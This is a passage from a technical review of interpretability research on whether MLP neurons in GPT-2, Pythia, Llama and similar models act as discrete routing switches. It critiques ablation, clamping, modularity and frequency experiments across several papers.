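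These results don't justify his broader conclusion that methods for editing facts in MLP weights actually change routing. He predicts that such edits will carry over to new phrasings but fail in domains where the routing differs. This remains a prediction, and evidence from the last layer of one small model gives it limited support.

### Helping at low consensus and harming at high consensus

Balogh also claims that the MLP helps when at most four of the seven consensus neurons fire and does harm when five or more do. To check this, he repeatedly resampled the tokens and recalculated the average change in the probability of the correct token. The 95% intervals excluded zero at every consensus level. The signs of the averages are therefore reliable, but they don't show a sharp boundary between two kinds of token, because an average that declines gradually from positive to negative also crosses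 zero.

The crossing point also depends on the measure. These are the corresponding figures from the first paper, which grouped tokens somewhat differently. A ratio above 1 means the MLP raises the average probability of the correct token. A negative change in rank means the MLP moves the correct token closer to the top of the list.

| Consensus neurons firing | Ratio of average probabilities | Change in average rank |
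|---|---|---|
| 0/7 | 1.15 | −33.9 |
| 1/7 | 1.08 | −45.1 |
| 2/7 | 1.05 | −22.4 |
| 3/7 | 1.03 | −12.3 |
| 4/7 | 0.97 | −8.4 |
| 5/7 | 0.94 | −9.9 |
| 6/7 | 0.90 | −13.4 |
| 7/7 | 0.85 | +4.9 |

The MLP becomes harmful at 4/7 when measured by average probability, but only at 7/7 when measured by rank. Removing it worsened perplexity at every level, so by that measure it never becomes harmful.

A layer that treats every token the same way can produce this disagreement. Suppose a model has to choose between two candidates at each position. At position A, the correct candidate leads by 3 points, which gives it a probability of 0.953. At position B, it trails by 5, which gives it a probability of 0.007. A layer then shrinks the gap at both positions by 30%, as a confidence-lowering neuron might. The correct candidate's probability falls to 0.891 at A and rises to 0.029 at B. The layer appears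 harmful when measured by average probability, which drops from 0.48 to 0.46, but perplexity improves from 12.5 to 6.2.

The same layer also produces a crossover from helpful to harmful. Shrinking the leads raises the average probability of the correct candidate in a group with one position like A for every nine like B, but lowers it in a group with equal numbers of each. The loss falls in both groups. The crossover can therefore reflect how often the model was already right, with no change in what the layer does. The same may be true of GPT-2 Small, because in the follow-up the average probability of its top candidate before the MLP rises from 0.057 at 0/7 to 0.249 at 7/7.

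Balogh still uses the phrase "functional necessity" in the follow-up, but also describes the routing program as diagnostic rather than causal. These descriptions can be compatible if the phrase refers to the whole MLP, which the model does need. The removals don't show that the routing program is necessary, because no experiment forces a token into the other supposed mode and finds the specific harm that a wrong route should cause.

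### Where the two papers disagree

Both papers describe the same layer of the same model on text from the same collection, but several of their basic figures differ.

| | *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* | *Darkness Visible* |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 2123 fires, threshold 0.1 | 11.3% of tokens | 70.9% of tokens |
| Average firing rate of the consensus neurons | about 75% | about 85% |
| Tokens at 0/7 | 2.3% | 0.1% |
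| Typical tokens at 0/7 | function words | paragraph breaks and rare word parts |
| MLP lowers the average probability of the correct token | from 4/7 | from 5/7 |
| Layers with consensus structure | 6 of 12 | only the last |

The follow-up uses absolute values, so it also counts a neuron as firing when its pre-activation is between about −1.5 and −0.25, where the neuron is mostly off. This could raise the firing rates, but it doesn't explain the peak near 0.3 in the output of neuron 2123.

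The tokens at 0/7 also seem to differ between the two papers. In the first paper, they are words such as "a" and "the", and the model predicts what follows them unusually well. In the follow-up, function words and punctuation dominate at 7/7 instead, and 27% of the tokens at 0/7 are paragraph breaks or rare word parts. The correct token can't be more probable than the model's top candidate, so the follow-up's average top probability of 0.057 before the MLP implies a perplexity of at least 17.5 without it, but the first paper reports 7.7. Both figures can be right only if the two groups contain largely different tokens.

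It is also unclear which tokens the follow-up counts as exceptions. In one comparison, no named neuron's firing rate drops more than 4% below usual when neuron 2123 fires. This is expected if neuron 2123 fires on 70.9% of tokens, because most tokens are then exceptions. But if exceptions are 11.3% of tokens, the result contradicts the first paper, where each consensus neuron fires on about 30% of exception tokens and 80% of the rest.

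The follow-up's automatic search missed so much in the last layer that its results for earlier layers don't overturn the first paper's. Balogh released code and data with the follow-up, so other researchers could apply both counting rules to the same tokens. Until someone does, the two papers' main figures shouldn't be combined as if they described the same groups.

### What the named neurons write

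Balogh also tested whether neuron 2123 responds to difficult sentence structure. He wrote or adapted 15 pairs of sentences, such as "After the dog struggled the vet took off the muzzle" and the same sentence with "scratched" in place of "struggled". In the second version, a reader may at first take "the vet" to be what the dog scratched. The neuron's average output at the word that resolves the structure was 0.102 in one version and 0.105 in the other, a difference easily explained by chance. A small effect could have gone unnoticed with so few pairs, but the neuron doesn't seem to be a general detector of difficult syntax.

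Balogh's data don't support his second conclusion from this experiment, that the versions with verbs like "scratched" are harder for GPT-2. He reports higher surprisal (the negative logarithm of a word's probability) for these versions in 10 of the 15 pairs, with a median difference of 3.1 bits, but his values for the individual pairs give 8 pairs and a median of 0.3 bits.

The neurons' output directions are more relevant to the question of discrete pathways. Balogh measured a cosine of 0.838 between the output vector of neuron 2123 and the average output vector of the consensus neurons, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Neurons that supposedly mark opposite modes therefore have similar outputs. Balogh concludes that they push the prediction toward the same safe vocabulary and differ mainly in the contexts where they fire.

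The consensus neurons may not affect the choice of words much, either. If neuron 2123 writes almost entirely in directions that the final matrix ignores, its cosine of 0.838 with the average consensus vector means that about 70% or more of that vector's squared length lies in those directions too. The consensus neurons might then mainly regulate the model's confidence. This inference assumes that Balogh and Stolfo et al. prepared the model's weights in comparable ways, and it needs a direct test.

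*Darkness Visible* describes what some influential neurons write and when they fire, but it doesn't establish that there is a switch. Its group removals, knockouts and transplants all alter neurons inside the MLP, whereas a switch would have to act on the MLP's input.

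## Rare and common tokens

Balogh started with neurons and then looked at which tokens made them fire. Three papers from 2025 start with how often tokens appear in the training data and look for neurons that matter mainly for rare tokens. Two of these papers also examine the attention that feeds the last MLP. Balogh's interventions did not alter that attention.

*Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) describes two hypotheses about how models process rare tokens. Under the modular hypothesis, the model contains something like an expert for rare tokens, whose specialist neurons cluster together, are reached by dedicated attention heads, and are either on or off. Under the distributed hypothesis, the specialist neurons are scattered among the components that process every token, are reached by ordinary attention, and vary in how active they are. The paper concludes that the distributed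 hypothesis is right, as does *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025). But a discrete pathway doesn't require everything in the modular hypothesis, because scattered neurons could still switch on together for some tokens and not for others.

### Ranking neurons by influence

Liu studied the last MLP of GPT-2 XL and of Pythia models with mean ablation, which holds a neuron at its average value. A neuron's influence is the absolute change in loss:

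influence = |loss with the neuron ablated − normal loss|

In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu and colleagues average these absolute changes over tokens, so rises and falls don't cancel, but the measure doesn't show whether the neuron helps or harms.

For common tokens, Liu found that influence falls with rank along a power law:

log(influence) ≈ −1.84 · log(rank) + constant

For rare tokens, the top 15 to 20 neurons lie more than 0.5 above such a line. If the logarithms are natural, each of these neurons has at least 1.6 times the influence that the line predicts. Liu calls them plateau neurons and concludes that the model uses them for rare tokens in addition to the neurons that suffice for common tokens.

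A power law this steep also concentrates influence in a few neurons. If it holds even for the most influential neurons, the first has 3.6 times the influence of the second, and the top 20 account for about 95% of the layer's summed influence. Common tokens would then also depend on a small set of neurons. Many of these may be the same neurons that rare tokens depend on, but Liu doesn't report the overlap between the two rankings. Liu describes the plateau neurons as largely inactive on common tokens, but influence on the loss doesn't measure activity.

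The plateau has no sharp edge either. Liu, Wang and Li (2025) found in an earlier paper, *Emergent Specialization*, that the slope of the curve changes abruptly where the least influential neurons begin, but not where the plateau ends. They counted 1.7% of the neurons in Pythia-410M (about 70 of 4,096) as plateau neurons, rather than 15 to 20.

### Rare as the next token

These experiments measure how well the model predicts rare tokens, so "rare" describes the next token. In "The doctor prescribed warfarin", the model predicts the start of "warfarin" at the position of "prescribed". The last MLP can't base its processing of that position on the next token, which isn't in the input yet. At most, it can respond to contexts in which rare words are likely.

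A neuron can also have more influence on rare tokens even if it does the same thing for every token. The layer in the earlier example shrinks every gap between two candidates' scores by 30%. This raises the loss by only 0.07 when the correct token leads, but lowers it by 1.48 when the correct token trails, as a rare token often does. Neurons that regulate confidence could therefore stand out in the ranking for rare tokens but not in the one for common tokens.

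Stolfo and colleagues, whose ablation method Liu and colleagues adopted, identified "token frequency neurons" in the same layer as the plateau neurons. These adjust tokens' scores according to how common the tokens are. One of them, neuron 417 in the last MLP of Pythia-410M, became more active on repeated text. When Stolfo and colleagues reversed that change, the loss rose a little on tokens where it had been low and fell by more on tokens where it had been high. Liu and colleagues don't report whether their plateau neurons include any token frequency neurons.

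*Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (2026) documents a similar problem in comparisons of whole layers. In five model instances, ablating early and late layers made the early layers appear to matter more for one of two text collections (maths problems and Wikipedia articles). The researchers separated the effect by type of predicted token in three of these instances and found it only for whitespace.

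The definition of "rare" also varies. In the main text of *No Clustering, No Routing*, Liu splits tokens at the 50th percentile of frequency. In the appendix, rare tokens appear fewer than 100 times in a large collection of web pages and common ones more than 10,000 times, with those in between excluded. In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu and colleagues draw the line at the 15th percentile, after removing the very rarest tokens because they behaved inconsistently. They report that the pattern is stable across several thresholds, which makes it more robust but doesn't show that there are two kinds of token. Showing that would require evidence that the plateau appears abruptly at some frequency instead of growing as tokens become rarer, but they don't report its height as a function of frequency.

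Special treatment doesn't always increase with rarity. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examined layer 0 of GPT-2 Small with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a layer's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features encode a single token, and 66.5% of these belong to tokens ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th in frequency, which make up about 18% of the vocabulary. Only 27.8% belong to the rarest 80% of the vocabulary.

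### Communities among the specialists

To test for clusters, Liu built a network in which each plateau neuron is a node and the link between two neurons is the correlation of their activations over 1,000 contexts. An algorithm then searched for the division into communities with the highest modularity. The standard formula is

Q = (1/2m) Σ_ij [A_ij − k_i k_j / 2m] δ(c_i, c_j)

Here A_ij is the weight of the link between neurons i and j, k_i is the total weight of neuron i's links, and m is the total weight of all links. δ(c_i, c_j) is 1 if the two neurons are in the same community and 0 otherwise. Q is the share of link weight that falls inside communities, minus the share expected if the links were random. Four neurons that form two separate pairs have a Q of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If all four are equally linked to one another, no division gives a higher Q than keeping them in one community, which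 gives 0.

Liu used a version of Q that handles negative correlations separately, and calculated it for excitatory and inhibitory plateau neurons as two groups. In GPT-2 XL, the excitatory group scored 0.11 and the inhibitory group 0.07, compared with 0.09 for random neurons. In Pythia-410M, they scored 0.05 and 0.03, compared with 0.04. None of the differences was statistically significant.

These results don't rule out a module for rare tokens. Each network contained only plateau neurons, so the test could only show whether the specialists split into smaller groups. If they all fired together as one unit, they would score close to 0, like the four equally linked neurons. Testing whether they form a unit within the layer would require including the other neurons. Neurons in an MLP also have no location, so the only clusters to find are patterns of activity, although Liu calls the specialists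 "spatially distributed".

*Distributed Specialization* reports a different set of results, with links based on mutual information, which captures relationships that correlation misses. It also reports an effective dimension, which is the number of independent directions needed to capture 95% of a group's variation, divided by the number of neurons in the group. A lower value means that the neurons vary together more.

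| Model | Effective dimension: plateau / random | Modularity: plateau / random |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.79 / 0.88 | 0.39 / 0.17 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.74 / 0.89 | 0.38 / 0.15 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.72 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.18 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.77 / 0.82 | 0.31 / 0.19 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.81 / 0.90 | 0.27 / 0.18 |

The plateau neurons have higher modularity in all five models, by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5. Liu and colleagues call the pattern inconsistent because only the difference in Pythia-2.8B was significant, and they conclude that the neurons are distributed. But if there were no real difference, the chance of the plateau neurons having higher modularity in all five comparisons would be only 1 in 32, assuming the comparisons are independent. Since GPT-2 XL appears in both papers, the null result in *No Clustering, No Routing* therefore seems to depend on how the links are defined.

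The evidence that the specialists act together is also mixed. In the main text of *Emergent Specialization*, Liu and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.41 between specialists' activations, compared with 0.03 for random neurons. In the appendix, the average correlations are only 0.004 to 0.052 for specialists and −0.007 to 0.017 for random neurons. Cosine similarity can be high merely because both neurons' activations are usually positive. For example, the activations (1, 2, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 2, 2) have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and a correlation of 0. Liu and colleagues also say that specialists avoid firing with other neurons, but the correlations between the two groups lie between −0.004 and 0.006, which indicates no relationship.

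### The search for a dedicated attention route

Liu first compared which positions attention heads attend to for rare and for common tokens. The two patterns had a correlation of 0.89. Attention was also about equally concentrated, with Gini coefficients of 0.34 and 0.32, where 0 means a head spreads its attention evenly. The comparison did not cover the information that heads copy from those positions, which could differ even when the positions are the same.

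Liu then ablated heads and measured the change in the plateau neurons' activation.

| What Liu ablated | Pythia-410M | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| The most influential head | −7.8% | −8.2% |
| A random head | −7.1% | −7.4% |
| All heads in one layer | −42.1% | −45.3% |
| A component outside attention | −1.3% | −1.1% |

(The conference abstract of *Distributed Specialization* describes the 7–8% as an effect on performance, but Liu measured activation.)

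If one head controlled access to the specialists, removing it should have a much larger effect than removing a random one. The results are evidence against such a head, but not against a group of heads that control access together. Pythia-410M has 16 heads per layer, and 16 drops of 7.1% would add up to 114%, so the heads' effects clearly overlap or cancel. The table also doesn't compare rare tokens with common ones, or plateau neurons with others. Removing a whole layer of attention probably disturbs many neurons on every kind of token.

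The procedure raises further doubts. According to the formula in the appendix, Liu multiplied a head's attention scores by zero before softmax, which makes the head attend equally to every position instead of removing its output. The appendix also places the ablated heads in layers 20 to 30, far from the last MLP in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu and colleagues tested heads in the last two layers of five models and again found that single heads had small effects. Oddly, in every model, the heads selected for being influential had slightly smaller effects than random heads.

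Even a flawless null result would not rule out a discrete pathway. In contexts where rare words are likely, an earlier MLP could write the directions that plateau neurons respond to, activating distinct neurons without any dedicated head. Testing this would require changing the MLP's input, as with the last layer of GPT-2 Small, and checking whether the specialists switch on together. Liu acknowledges that the findings are correlational and cover only the last MLP and nearby attention.

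### How the specialists develop in training

*Emergent Specialization* also tracks the neurons through training. Early on, even the most influential neurons fit the power law. Liu and colleagues then observed a growing deviation that began in roughly the top four neurons and later extended to about the top 20. The plateau therefore develops gradually, which is compatible with either hypothesis about the finished model.

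They also compared the weights of specialists and random neurons. For each group, they computed a matrix of the products between its neurons' weight vectors and examined the matrix's eigenvalues, which show how the weights' total size divides among independent directions. A spectrum is heavy-tailed if a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest. The Hill estimator measures this as

α = 1 / average of ln(λ_i / λ_k)

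where the average covers the k largest eigenvalues and λ_k is the smallest of them. The eigenvalues 8, 4, 2 and 1 give an α of about 1, while 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1 give about 7.4. Specialists had values from 1.57 to 4.30, and random neurons had values from 6.37 to 9.33. The gap persisted through most of training, and Liu and colleagues report the same direction of difference in *Distributed Specialization*.

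*Emergent Specialization* interprets the heavy tails as a sign of functional specialization. However, the theory it relies on associates specialization with values below 2, and only three of the paper's ten specialist groups have values that low. A few neurons with unusually long weight vectors would also produce a heavy tail, and the entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues identified have long output vectors. Comparing the specialist groups with other highly influential neurons would be more informative than comparing them with random neurons.

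### The same task with rare and common words

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether word frequency changes a model's computation when the task stays the same. They gave five Pythia models prompts of the form "A B C D … A B C", where the correct continuation is D. All the words in a prompt came from one of four frequency bands, matched for word length. For each band, they searched for a circuit, a set of components and connections that accounts for the behaviour.

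The circuits for different bands differed slightly more than circuits from repeated searches within one band. But connections selected for only one band helped almost as much on the others. In Pythia-410M, adding them to the connections common to all conditions raised accuracy by 45.0 percentage points on their own band and by 43.4 points on the others. The method can detect real differences, since in six small models trained to either copy or use a memorised table, depending on a cue, the connections specific to one route didn't help with the other.

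Makou and colleagues also copied the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the donor prompt at least 94% of the time. This result is weaker evidence of a shared route because the swap worked best in late layers, where the residual stream may already contain the answer regardless of how the model computed it.

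These experiments treat each MLP as a single unit, so they can't rule out a small set of specialized neurons inside one. Predictions did settle later for low-frequency words, at 78% to 90% of the models' depth, compared with 61% to 72% for high-frequency words. Late MLPs contributed slightly more for low-frequency words, which fits Liu's emphasis on the last layer, but Makou and colleagues could not identify the cause of the delay.

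## Clamping the negative inputs of a few neurons in larger models

*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning et al., 2025) tested a small set of specialised neurons in the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, dense models about sixty times as large as GPT-2 Small. It clamped the pre-activations of about 1% of the neurons in every layer, but only on tokens where those pre-activations were negative. This badly damaged grammar in two of the three models, even though an on-off description would count most of these neurons as off on those tokens.

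### Neurons with an unusual spread of values

Over many tokens, most neurons' pre-activations roughly follow a bell curve. Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, found a few in every layer that don't, and named them Wasserstein neurons after the measure they used. They first rescaled each neuron's values to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then computed

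W = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(z) − Φ⁻¹(z)| dz

Here F⁻¹(z) is the value below which a fraction z of the neuron's rescaled values fall, and Φ⁻¹(z) is the same for a standard normal distribution. The formula lines up the two sets of values in order and averages the gaps between them. A neuron whose values are exactly normally distributed scores 0. In Llama-2-7B, an ordinary neuron scored 0.050 and a Wasserstein neuron scored 0.524.

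A neuron that took only two values, each on half of the tokens, would score about 0.54. But a high score doesn't imply two groups of tokens, because an exponential distribution, which has a single peak and one long tail, scores about 0.3. Asymmetry partly explains which neurons are selected. The overlaps that Kong and colleagues report for Llama 3.1 8B imply that 39% to 69% of the Wasserstein neurons in each layer are also among the 1% with the most asymmetric distributions.

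A second measure, mapping difficulty, describes how far a neuron pushes similar inputs apart. For two inputs x₁ and x₂ with pre-activations y₁ and y₂, it uses the ratio

(|y₁ − y₂| / median gap between outputs) / (‖x₁ − x₂‖ / largest gap between inputs)

and averages this over many pairs. If two inputs are a quarter as far apart as the most distant pair, and their pre-activations differ by twice the median gap, the ratio is 8. The two measures largely agree. In each layer of Llama, 80% to 91% of the top 1% of neurons by one measure are also in the top 1% by the other.

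As in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, any sorting of tokens must happen before the MLP. If a neuron's pre-activations form two clusters, the input vectors already formed two clusters along the direction of that neuron's input weights.

Sawmya and colleagues also grouped each layer's inputs into clusters and gave each cluster its own copy of the weights, with 90% of them set to zero. These copies reproduced the Wasserstein neuron's values 77% better than a single pruned copy for all inputs, and an ordinary neuron's values 18% better. Different clusters evidently occupy different parts of a Wasserstein neuron's range. But the researchers added the clusters and separate copies themselves, so this result is no more evidence of a built-in switch than Balogh's gate was.

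### The one-sided clamp

The three larger models use gated neurons, which compute two numbers from the input instead of one. As *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) sets out, a neuron's value is

SiLU(a) · b

where a and b come from two separate weight vectors. SiLU is a close relative of GELU, with the formula SiLU(a) = a / (1 + e⁻ᵃ). Kong and colleagues replaced a with

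a′ = max(a, 0)

in the chosen neurons and left b alone. If a is 5, nothing changes. If a is −1, it becomes 0, and since SiLU(0) is 0, the neuron then contributes nothing. The clamp is therefore zero ablation on the tokens where a is negative and has no effect on the rest.

Clamping can remove a large contribution even though SiLU never goes below about −0.28, because SiLU's output is multiplied by b. With a = −1, the neuron's value is about −2.15 when b = 8 and +2.15 when b = −8. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) points out that the four combinations of signs can have quite different functions in the same neuron.

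In larger models, even a small percentage of the neurons can number in the thousands. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, so clamping 1% of them means clamping about 143 per layer and 4,600 in total.

### Damage to grammar and to other abilities

Clamping the top 2% of Wasserstein neurons in each layer doubled perplexity on Wikipedia text in Llama and Mistral. Doubling it in Qwen required clamping the top 5%. Clamping the same number of random neurons had a far smaller effect.

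Kong and colleagues then tested grammar with pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as "The keys to the cabinet are here" and the same sentence with "is". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. BLiMP (the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs) has 67,000 such pairs covering a wide range of constructions. TSE (Targeted Syntactic Evaluation) has about 350,000 pairs that test subject-verb agreement, reflexives such as "himself", and words such as "ever" that usually need a negation.

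As a control, Kong and colleagues applied the same clamp to the neurons with the lowest Wasserstein distances, clamping more of them until perplexity rose as much as it had with 1% of the Wasserstein neurons. This took about 50% of all neurons in Mistral, 35% to 40% in Llama and 20% in Qwen. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Other" is the average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests of science, common sense, reading and truthfulness.

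| Model | Test | Unmodified | 1% Wasserstein | Equal-damage control | 1% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| | Other | 73.8 | 69.9 | 63.3 | 73.9 |
| Mistral 7B | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| | Other | 73.2 | 72.3 | 65.1 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
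| | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |
| | Other | 74.9 | 72.9 | 73.2 | 74.8 |

In Llama and Mistral, the Wasserstein clamp lowers TSE accuracy almost to chance, while the control slightly raises it. On the other tests, the control does more harm than the Wasserstein clamp. These opposite effects are good evidence that the two sets of neurons contribute to different abilities, because if grammar were simply more fragile than other abilities, the control should have damaged it too.

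The contrast does not hold in Qwen, where the Wasserstein clamp does slightly more harm than the control on the other tests too. Its effect is still largest on TSE, at 6.2 points compared with 2.4 for the control, but this is much weaker evidence of specialisation. The BLiMP losses are smaller than Kong and colleagues' phrase "large drops" suggests. Even in Mistral the loss is 5.4 points, and the model still prefers the grammatical sentence in more than three quarters of the pairs. The clamp therefore seems to disable particular constructions rather than grammar in general.

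The control could be stricter, since it compares a few influential neurons with thousands of weak ones instead of with other influential neurons. Sawmya and colleagues made such a comparison by removing weights from 3% of the neurons in Llama-3-8B. Pruning Wasserstein neurons raised perplexity more than pruning the neurons with the largest average values, variance or weights. But this comparison measured overall damage, so it doesn't show whether those other neurons also matter more for grammar than for other abilities.

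### Which words, which layers and when in training

Kong and colleagues also compared the two interventions token by token in Llama, after subtracting the difference in average loss between them. With that difference removed, the Wasserstein clamp raised the loss more than the control did on determiners such as "the", punctuation, auxiliaries such as "has", and particles such as "not", but not on nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. This comparison shows only how the damage divides among the word classes, so nouns and verbs may well have become harder to predict too.

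Like "rare" in Liu's experiments, these word classes describe the token the model has to predict, so a large effect on determiners doesn't show that the model processes determiners in a separate mode.

Kong and colleagues divided Llama's 32 layers into eight groups of four and clamped one group at a time to see where clamping did the most damage. Clamping the first four layers had the largest effect, raising the error on words like "ever" by 20%. On BLiMP, clamping the early layers most affected subject-verb agreement and ellipsis, where a sentence omits words that the context supplies. When they clamped successive groups together, errors accumulated as the clamping extended to deeper layers.

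Kong and colleagues suggest that the early layers matter more because they work out grammatical information that the later layers build on. This is plausible, but early layers would probably look important anyway, because a disturbance there passes through every later layer, while one in the last layer affects only the final scores. Applying the equal-damage control to each group of layers would help to separate these explanations, but Kong and colleagues applied it only to the whole model.

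The neurons acquire their unusual distributions early in training. Kong and colleagues used saved checkpoints of several Pythia models to track the neurons in the second MLP that were in the top 1% at the end of training. These neurons' Wasserstein distances rose sharply within the first 50 billion tokens. Sawmya and colleagues had found that the change occurred at 10 to 20 billion tokens in Pythia-1.4B. They saw no sign that the neurons' weights received more updates than others, whereas Kong and colleagues found that the weights changed more than average early in training and less later.

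TSE accuracy rose along with the Wasserstein distances, but a model gets better at many things during training. Kong and colleagues therefore clamped the same 5% of neurons in Pythia 1.4B at successive points in training. The further the neurons' distributions had moved from a bell curve, the more the clamp damaged grammar, and neither control showed this relationship. Some of the increase in damage may be unavoidable, since a half-trained model that is close to guessing has little accuracy to lose. The relationship is gradual, with no sign of a switch appearing at a particular point.

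### "For" and "the", both negative

Kong and colleagues examined neuron 5176 in the second MLP of Pythia 1.4B. They formed 1,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia text and picked the ten that the neuron separated most, relative to how similar the inputs were. Most of the words in these pairs are function words, such as "for" and "the", which form one pair. In eight of the ten pairs, including this one, both pre-activations are negative, but one is much lower than the other.

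Pythia uses GELU and has no second number b, so the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the token "for" has a pre-activation of −0.5, "the" has −3, and a third token has 0.26.

| Token | Pre-activation | After GELU | Output above 0.1? | Absolute output above 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "for" | −0.5 | −0.154 | no | yes |
| "the" | −3 | −0.004 | no | no |
| third token | 0.26 | 0.157 | yes | yes |

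The last two columns show the neuron's state under the firing rules in Balogh's two papers on GPT-2 Small. Under the first rule, the neuron is off on both "for" and "the", although it contributes almost forty times as much to the residual stream on "for". The second rule separates these two tokens but groups "for" with the third token, on which the neuron pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction.

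A third category for clearly negative outputs would fix this example, but it would still divide a continuous range. The pre-activation's distance below zero isn't a reliable guide to the output either. GELU(−0.25) and GELU(−1.5) are both about −0.100, so later layers receive nearly the same contribution from two different pre-activations. One needs the actual output value to describe what the neuron passes on.

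This is a direct problem for describing an MLP by which of its neurons are on. Balogh's own results contain a hint of it, since exact activations predicted the size of the layer's output considerably better than on-off states did. But nobody has tested whether the last layer of GPT-2 Small relies on negative values as the early layers of Pythia seem to.

The problem may also be smaller in newer models. In every layer of Pythia 1.4B except one, at least 30% of the pairs that the most selective neurons separate furthest have two negative values. In Llama 3.1 8B, most such pairs have one positive and one negative value, which a threshold near zero would separate. The clamp did more grammatical damage in Llama's layers with more pairs of negative values. But Kong and colleagues treat this correlation as only suggestive, because the clamp erases the whole difference between two negative values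 by setting both to zero, but only part of the difference when one value is positive.

Other neurons in the same layer of Pythia separate different groups of tokens. Neuron 1168 separates "and" from a variety of other tokens, neuron 4093 mainly separates past-tense verbs, and neuron 5776 separates numbers. A token can therefore be at one extreme for one neuron and in the middle for another. If tokens had a few distinct modes, we would expect many neurons to divide them in the same way.

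Neuron 5176 has several peaks in the negative part of its distribution, which satisfies the first condition for a discrete pathway. But in the second MLP, a token's vector probably still strongly reflects its embedding, so each peak might correspond to one or two very common words. The peaks would then reflect the vocabulary more than modes of processing.

### Zero compared with a typical negative value

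The clamp does two things at once. It removes the differences between tokens with negative values, and it shifts all of them to zero. With the illustrative numbers for "for" and "the", the outputs −0.154 and −0.004 have an average of −0.079. Replacing both with this average would erase the difference but keep the usual level. Replacing both with zero also removes the level. The average squared change from zeroing is

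(average output)² + variance of the outputs = 0.0063 + 0.0056

so slightly more than half of the disturbance in this example has nothing to do with telling "for" and "the" apart.

Holding the neurons at a typical negative value would separate the two effects. If this did as much damage as zeroing, the damage would come from losing the differences between tokens, as the title of Kong and colleagues' paper implies. If it did little damage, later layers may mainly depend on a steady contribution that zeroing removes. In a gated neuron, researchers would have to choose between fixing a alone, which leaves a contribution proportional to b, and fixing the product of SiLU(a) and b.

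Kong and colleagues did not try replacing negative SiLU outputs with a typical negative value, but they did reverse the sign of these outputs while keeping their size. Doing so for 2% of the neurons in Llama raised perplexity from 6.5 to 2,277. They conclude that the sign itself carries essential information. However, reversing a value changes it only twice as much as zeroing it does, yet it raised the loss more than eight times as much, so the model may have been in a state that no text would produce. The result suggests that a typical negative value would do less harm than zero because it keeps the sign right, but it doesn't show how much less.

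Even the zeroing experiment shows only what a finished model depends on, which a model trained differently may not need. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) gives an example involving large positive values of a. Suppressing them damaged trained models with ordinary gated neurons, but models trained from the start with a gate that closes at large positive values performed nearly as well as the ordinary ones. Models with ReLU can't pass on negative values at all, so they must handle grammar in some other way.

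The Wasserstein neurons' negative values are thus necessary for normal performance in these models, and some predicted words depend on them more than others do. Nobody has shown that these values set a token's mode. After the clamp, neuron 5176 has the value 0 for both "for" and "the", so neither word is treated as the other normally is. A test of routing would instead swap the values of all the Wasserstein neurons in a layer between "for" and "the", and check whether the later layers then process each word as they normally process the other.

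## First tokens and delimiters in the middle layers

In many language models, a few values in the first token's residual stream become thousands of times larger than typical ones. These values appear abruptly in an early layer, stay almost constant through the middle layers and disappear near the end. In some models, they also appear at full stops and line breaks. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) named them massive activations and defined them as values that exceed 100 and are at least about 1,000 times the median.

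### Which tokens have them

The table shows the five largest values, ignoring sign, in a middle layer of three models. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, and the other two are dense.

| Model | Five largest values | Median | Tokens with massive activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2,622; 1,547; 802; 477; 157 | 0.2 | the first token; the first full stop or line break |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,264; 781; 51; 51; 47 | 0.4 | the first token |
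| Mixtral 8x7B | 7,100; 5,296; 1,015; 468; 303 | 0.3 | the first token; delimiters; some words such as "and" and "of" |

In Llama 2 7B, the massive values always lie in the same two of the 4,096 dimensions, 1415 and 2533. The separation between massive values and the rest is clearest in Llama 2 13B, where the values drop from 781 straight to 51. In Mixtral they decline more gradually, from 183 for the tenth largest to 91 for the hundredth, so the cut-off for calling a value massive is more arbitrary.

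Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations only at the first token in GPT-2. Balogh saw no switch in the middle layers of GPT-2 Small, but a switch at only one position per passage would barely change counts over all tokens. In Mistral 7B, Falcon-40B and Llama 2 70B, delimiters and some short words also have massive activations. In Llama 2 70B, numerals such as "2" have them only in certain contexts, such as dates.

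### How a token acquires an extreme value

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the process in Llama and Qwen models, with the most detail on Llama 2 7B. The process starts in attention, where the first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to its normalised vector in every text. This map turns the vector towards a direction, s, which acts as a trigger in a later MLP.

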